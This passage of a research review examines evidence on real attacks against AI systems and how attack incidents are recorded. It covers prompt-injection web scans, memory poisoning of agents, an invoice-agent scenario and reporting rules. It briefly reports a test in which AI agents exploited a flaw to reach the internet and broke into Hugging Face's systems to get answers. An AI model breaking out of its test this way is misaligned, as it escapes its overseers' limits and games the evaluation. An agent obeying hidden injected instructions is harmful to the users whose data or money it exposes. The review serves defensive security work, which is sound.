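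Attacks may also be genuinely rare because attackers have few openings. Grosse and colleagues suggest in their 2024 paper on access that practitioners' low concern may reflect a small attack surface, since companies give outsiders little access to their models. This fits the survey of 139 participants. Most of those who considered poisoning irrelevant said outsiders could not reach their data, and most of those who dismissed evasion said an attacker could not reach the inputs.

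The available evidence is not enough to determine how much each explanation contributes. It shows that attackers use crude methods against AI systems and that these methods sometimes work, but not how many attacks there are or whether computed attacks are rare or just unseen.

### Whether agents change the picture

Pustozerova and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that attackers prefer conventional methods such as phishing. They cited only two papers, from 2023 and 2024, including *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. Few organisations were running agents when that research was done, so the claim is better supported for conventional models than for agents.

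The same paper lists vulnerabilities specific to agents. Attackers could exploit EchoLeak and ShareLeak through the data an agent uses, and Reprompt through its context (the text the model is processing). They could exploit a flaw in the coding assistant GitHub Copilot through the tools it can operate. All four have entries in CVE, the standard public list of known software vulnerabilities. An entry shows that a weakness existed, but not that a criminal used it.

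Demonstrations by researchers need the same caution. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. Their targets included Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, and one of the methods was to poison an agent's memory. These results suggest that agents are easy to attack and give reason to expect real attacks, but they are not records of real attacks.

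Pustozerova and colleagues show that counts of incidents involving agents are rising too, using data from the OECD's AI incident monitor and a separate classification of agent incidents. But the monitor also records hazards, and in some incidents the agent is the attacker. LawAI describes a test in which OpenAI's agents exploited an unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face's systems to obtain the answers. Nobody had attacked the agents, so while an incident like this belongs in a record of what AI does, it is not evidence of how often people attack AI.

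The most direct evidence of attacks on agents concerns prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in web pages, emails and other material that an agent reads. Researchers can search the public web for these instructions without waiting for victims to notice or report an attack.

Google searched the web for prompt injections in a study published on 23 April 2026, according to Search Engine World's *Google Says Prompt Injection Moving From Theory Into Real Abuse*. Its researchers looked for typical phrases in Common Crawl, an archive that adds snapshots of 2–3 billion web pages every month. They used the Gemini model to judge the intent behind each match, then checked the results by hand. Most of the initial matches were harmless, often articles explaining prompt injection.

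Much of what remained was mild. Some authors played pranks on AI assistants, such as making them change tone, while others promoted their own business or told AI systems to stay away. A small number tried to steal data, and some tried to make an agent delete the user's files. Google found few signs of the advanced techniques that researchers had published in 2025. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google published no counts with that figure, so the increase could be a handful of pages or thousands.

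In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari (2026) confirmed 15,300 injected instructions on 11,700 pages among 1.2 billion web addresses, or about one page in 100,000. About 70% of the instructions were in parts of the page that a browser does not display. The instructions targeted search systems, customer-support agents and hiring software, among others, and their purposes ranged from disrupting AI systems and manipulating reputations to protecting content and detecting bots.

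These counts include many authors whom few people would call attackers. A site owner who asks AI crawlers not to copy an article is defending the site, even if the request is invisible to human readers. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, a November 2026 study of the software platform GitHub, separates attacks from the hidden text that projects use to coordinate their own agents.

The intent is clearer in other cases. In July, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. In August, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools for such attacks. The websites are evidence of real attempts, but not of whether any agent obeyed the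 hidden instructions.

Prompt injection weakens premise 2's claim that attackers ignore the AI component, because the attacker is trying to control the model itself, but it supports the claim that their methods are simple. Anyone who can write a sentence can attempt it without querying the model or having its weights or training data. Pustozerova and colleagues can therefore be right that attackers have not used optimised attacks on a large scale, even if attacks on agents become common.

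The rate of one page in 100,000 is also a poor measure of the danger. Thousands of agents may read the same popular page, and an attacker who wants one company's data can email its agent directly, which a scan of public pages would miss. Google's scan left out most social media too. Google expects attempts to become more common and more sophisticated, because agents are now capable enough to be worth hijacking and attackers can use agents to automate their own work.

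Zenity Labs' *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* argues that knowledge of how adversaries attack AI has not kept up with the spread of agents. Zenity is a security company with a commercial interest in that message, but the web scans support it in one respect, because they can find only the instructions that attackers leave in public. Only the organisation running an agent can find out what the agent read and did next, and only if the organisation kept a record.

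## Incident reports: what to record when an AI system is attacked

Suppose a company's AI agent answers customer emails. Language models cannot reliably tell instructions from other text, a weakness of the whole technology. This weakness becomes a vulnerability in the agent if strangers can email it and it can look up customer records. An attempt to exploit the vulnerability, such as an email with hidden instructions to forward the records, is an attack even if the agent ignores the instructions. If the agent obeys and the records leak, the result is an incident.

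CVE lists vulnerabilities, so it can't show how often anyone exploits them, while a collection of incidents omits vulnerabilities that nobody has exploited yet. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) proposes separate but linked records for vulnerabilities and incidents, because one vulnerability can lead to many incidents and one incident can involve several vulnerabilities.

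### Safety reports and security reports

Safety work protects people from an AI system, whereas security work protects the system from attackers. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that security reports therefore need more information about the attacker. If a hospital's chatbot recommends a dangerous dose, a safety report records who was harmed and how badly. If someone tampered with the chatbot's data, a security report must also explain how the attacker gained access to it. Without that explanation, other hospitals with the same supplier cannot tell whether they are exposed.

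The European standards body ETSI also notes a "basic bifurcation" between the information needed for AI safety and for AI security in its technical specification *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 1* (2026). *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 2* (2026) sets out a common record based on the OECD's work, with fields for severity, type of harm, intentionality and affected parties, but none specifically for the attacker's access or method. Part 3 is to be a separate security record. Bieringer and colleagues report that ETSI chose their taxonomy in late 2025 as the basis for a standard, though elsewhere in the paper they discuss what could follow "if" it gains acceptance.

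Their own definition doesn't quite separate safety from security. It defines an AI security incident as an event that affects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system and leads to harm to people, critical infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment. It mentions no attacker, so a power cut that disables a hospital's diagnostic model could qualify. The reporting form makes up for this with a question about the attacker's intent. The definition also requires harm, which excludes cases where an attacker takes control of an agent but is stopped before doing any damage. A database meant to help others prevent attacks should include such cases.

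### What the existing collections contain

McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, recalls starting the AI Incident Database in late 2018, following the example of aviation, which systematically studies its accidents to avoid repeating them. The non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative runs the database, whose editors gather published reports about each incident and include near misses as well as actual harm. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, counted more than 750 incidents, supported by over 3,000 reports.

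Bieringer and colleagues compared this database with eight other collections, using entry counts from July 2026:

| Collection | Entries, July 2026 | Sources |
|---|---|---|
| OECD AI incident monitor | over 16,600 | Research papers, media |
| Huntr | over 2,300 | Users' submissions |
| AI Risk Database | over 2,000 | Users' submissions |
| AI Vulnerability Database | over 1,500 | Research papers, media |
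| AI Incident Database | over 1,500 | Research papers, media |
| Political Deepfakes Incidents Database | 200 | Media |
| Language Model Vulnerabilities and Exposures | 136 | Research papers, media, users' submissions |
| Grosse and colleagues' collection | 32 | Anonymous reports |
| MITRE ATLAS case studies | 31 | Research papers, media |

Six of the nine collections draw on the media, and only Grosse and colleagues' collection of 32 incidents uses anonymous reports. Together, the nine have more than 24,000 entries, although some events probably appear in several collections. Most of the larger collections mix attacks with other kinds of harm, and the comparison lists Huntr as covering conventional security rather than AI security.

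Published reports seldom contain the technical details that a defender needs. Paeth and colleagues describe a scheme for classifying the technical causes of failures, which editors had applied to 188 incidents. Editors can mark a cause as known or likely, because they often have to infer it from incomplete reports. Some reports of autonomous vehicle accidents give so little technical detail that the editors cannot tell one accident from another.

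People who discover a vulnerability may have nowhere to report it. Of the 264 AI vendors examined in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, 36% had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities, and only 18% explicitly addressed AI security in their disclosure documents.

All this strongly supports the premise that organisations share too little about attacks. It is weaker evidence that they record too little, because they may keep records that outsiders never see. McGregor writes that many companies collect user complaints, bug reports and known flaws in their models without calling them incidents, but that the network of companies and governments meant to share incident data has not developed as hoped.

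MITRE, the organisation behind CVE, has announced its own initiative for sharing AI incidents. Bieringer and colleagues developed their taxonomy at about the same time. They see similarities between the two but say theirs describes a system's purpose, suppliers and existing security measures in more detail.

### Why CVE suits AI badly

CVE dates from 1999 and works best when a flaw belongs to a particular product and the maker can fix it. In 2025, Bieringer and colleagues recast their paper as *Mind the Gap*, which argues that AI vulnerabilities often don't fit this pattern. The argument and the taxonomy have since become separate papers. Pustozerova and colleagues cite *Mind the Gap* as published in the 2026 proceedings of SaTML, a conference on trustworthy machine learning, but they give the page numbers of *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*.

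*Mind the Gap* gives the example of a string of characters that makes a language model repeat its training data. Suppose a researcher finds a string that makes a company's chatbot print a stranger's phone number. The company keeps its model confidential, so outsiders can't study the flaw, and publishing the string would let anyone obtain the number. Nearly all language models memorise some of their training text, so the report would describe one instance of a general weakness, and thousands of other strings might deserve reports too. The company can block this string, but the others would still work, and methods for removing the underlying weakness are immature. The cause is also hard to trace, because it could lie in the data, the training, a supplier's model or a filter that should have caught the output.

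Bieringer and colleagues propose recording which weaknesses attackers exploit, so this report would count as a case of memorisation. The researcher would share the string in a batch with other harmful inputs instead of filing a separate report for each. To explain the flaw publicly, the researcher would reproduce its cause on a public model, perhaps with a different string. An independent body would check that the public model shows the same weakness and would keep the original model's name secret.

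This would protect the company's model, but the check may be difficult. Two models can memorise different text, and an attacker may need different methods to extract it. Bieringer and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unclear how far an attack on one AI system carries over to another. A public demonstration could also help attackers target similar models, so the independent body would have to decide when to release it.

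The same body would give researchers controlled access to the reports, publish sensitive data only in aggregate and undergo regular audits. Bieringer and colleagues prefer it to a national agency because CVE's operator warned in April 2025 that its US government funding was running out. They also prefer it to insurance companies, which might have their own interest in the data. But an independent body needs funding too, and relying on a few large AI companies for it would create a similar conflict of interest.

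### Testing the taxonomy

To design the taxonomy, the team asked twelve experts in mid-2024 what they wanted from a reporting scheme. The resulting form covers the model's type and version, its intended and actual use, and the origin of its data, weights and code. It also covers the attack, the defences in place, the harm, and whether the same attack could affect other systems.

Another field records who had access to the data, the model and the queries. If companies filled it in, researchers could compare the access that real attackers used with the access that attack papers assume. In their survey of 271 practitioners, Grosse and her colleagues could only ask what access outsiders had.

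Three members of the team tested the form on five incidents from existing databases. They measured their agreement with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of tags two people share by the number of distinct tags they used in total. For example, if each person assigns 12 tags and they share 10, the index is 10/14, or about 0.71. The average in the test was also about 0.71, and individual incidents ranged from 0.65 to 0.78. Agreement between ChatGPT and the human coders was lower, at around 0.55, so the team recommends using language models only to assist human coders.

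Five incidents are a very small sample, and the coders had helped design the form. They disagreed most about how to classify the harm, partly because two of them knew much less about the subject than the third. They also disagreed about whether an incident could affect other systems, although warning others is one of the main reasons for collecting reports. Early reviewers called the form bureaucratic and said it asked for information that reporters might not know or want to share. Bieringer and colleagues reply that organisations do not have to use the whole form, but have not yet decided which fields should be mandatory.

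### What agents add

The taxonomy does not cover AI agents. Pustozerova and colleagues try to address this omission with contributions from 23 experts in universities and industry, which Pustozerova and Grosse combined as editorial authors. A report on a conventional model may need only an input and an output, but an agent acts over a sequence of steps, which the paper calls its trajectory, and the cause of an incident can be many steps back.

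Imagine an agent that pays a company's invoices. On Monday it reads an email with hidden instructions and saves a false bank account for a supplier in its memory. On Thursday an employee asks it to pay the supplier, and it sends the money to the attacker. Nothing in Thursday's request looks suspicious. The proposed scheme would record the earlier steps as well:

| What to record | What it could reveal in this case |
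|---|---|
| Messages and reasoning | Why the agent accepted the new account |
| Data read and written, with its origin | The email and the change to memory |
| Tools available and tools used | How the agent made the payment, and to which account |
| Autonomy allowed and exercised | Whether a person had to approve the payment, and whether anyone did |
| Identity and chain of delegation | Whose permissions the agent used and who started the task |
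| Other agents and their messages | Whether another agent passed on the false account |

The scheme records what an agent could do and what it did, since an agent may have access to ten tools but use only one in an incident. The defined trust boundaries also matter, because an agent can faithfully carry out a dangerous instruction from a legitimate user. Whether this counts as a security incident depends on the threat model. A company that trusts all its employees may treat a harmful request from one of them as misuse. If its threat model includes malicious insiders, the same request is an attack.

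The scheme is thorough but would be expensive to follow, because companies would have to store large amounts of text, some of it personal, and protect the logs from tampering. The list includes the authentication tokens an agent used. A copied token can work like a stolen password, so a safer log would identify the token without storing it in usable form. Pustozerova and colleagues call the scheme preliminary and leave open how to collect and store the data efficiently. They don't report testing it on real incidents, as was done on a small scale for the earlier taxonomy.

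### What the law requires

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. A serious incident involves a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. According to the text reproduced by ETSI, providers normally have at most 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

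Pustozerova and colleagues point out that agent vulnerabilities such as EchoLeak fall outside Article 73 unless they lead to one of the listed harms. If the invoice agent's operator noticed the false account on Wednesday and deleted it, there would be no serious incident to report, although other companies could learn from the attack. General cybersecurity law may require a report in some cases, but not necessarily one with AI-specific details.

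Pustozerova and colleagues write that Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for some and 2 August 2028 for others. The postponed chapter includes the rules on keeping logs, so the duty to report applies before the duty to keep much of the evidence. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so it is also unclear how much effect it can have in the meantime. Article 55, which is outside the postponed chapter, separately requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

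The future logging rules require companies to keep logs for at least six months, but they don't specify how to record tool calls, changes to memory or delegation. If an attacker plants a false instruction in an agent's memory and waits seven months to use it, the company may have legally deleted the evidence by then.

California's SB 53 requires reports of certain critical safety incidents. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, would define terms such as "security incident" and prepare for federal reporting. McGregor recommends that governments start with security incidents because they already have experience collecting security data, and because companies are less likely to resist than if governments collected evidence that their products cause harm.

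### Objections to specialised reporting

One objection to specialised reporting is that existing schemes can cover AI with a few additions. CVE already lists EchoLeak and other flaws in agents, and *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* notes that vendors may see no need for new rules when an AI flaw violates an ordinary security goal, for example by letting an attacker run code on a company's servers. This objection is persuasive for fixable flaws in a single product, but weaker for memorisation and other weaknesses that many models share. CVE was also never meant to record incidents. Supporters of specialised reporting also want to build on what exists. The taxonomy copies parts of CVE's structure, and Pustozerova and colleagues recommend expanding current schemes. Adding new fields to existing reports is therefore easier to justify than creating an entirely separate system.

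Companies may also avoid reporting because they fear lawsuits. McGregor explains that a detailed record of harm can become evidence against the company that wrote it. In March 2026 a US jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction, and roughly 2,000 similar suits were pending. McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and let their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements. This may make a company's own products safer, but it does little to help other companies or researchers.

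Reporting an attack may be less risky for a company because the report presents it as a victim, but some risk remains. Many of the 32 incidents that Grosse and colleagues collected arose because organisations had neglected established security practice, and a claimant's lawyer would look for such neglect. EU aviation law offers a partial answer. It combines mandatory and voluntary reporting with the removal of identifying details and non-punitive treatment of those who report. Pustozerova and colleagues see this as evidence that a duty to report can coexist with protection for the reporter. AI regulators would have to offer similar protection before they could expect equally candid reports.

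Reports can also create security risks. A compromised agent may alter its own logs, and an attacker might provoke an incident to force a company to disclose secrets. Publishing only totals reduces the risk of disclosure but doesn't remove it. Suppose an agency publishes the number of incidents in an industry only when it has at least five. A company could submit four false reports under different names. If the agency then publishes a total of five, the company knows that another company reported an incident, and in a small industry it may guess which one. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest replacing free text with broad categories, which reveal less but make the reports less useful to engineers. The agency would need to verify reports and keep the full evidence separate from what it publishes.

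Better incident reports would still not show how common attacks are, because the number of reports depends on which attacks companies notice and disclose. A legal duty to report would make companies disclose a larger share of attacks, but it would not help them notice more, and a duty that applied only when an attack caused harm would miss failed attacks. Calculating a rate also requires a denominator, such as the number of systems or inputs observed. Researchers could get a better estimate by monitoring a representative group of companies in the same way over time and counting both failed and successful attacks. That would require reliable detection, and Bieringer and colleagues write that nobody yet knows how to monitor AI systems to catch the largest share of attacks with limited resources.
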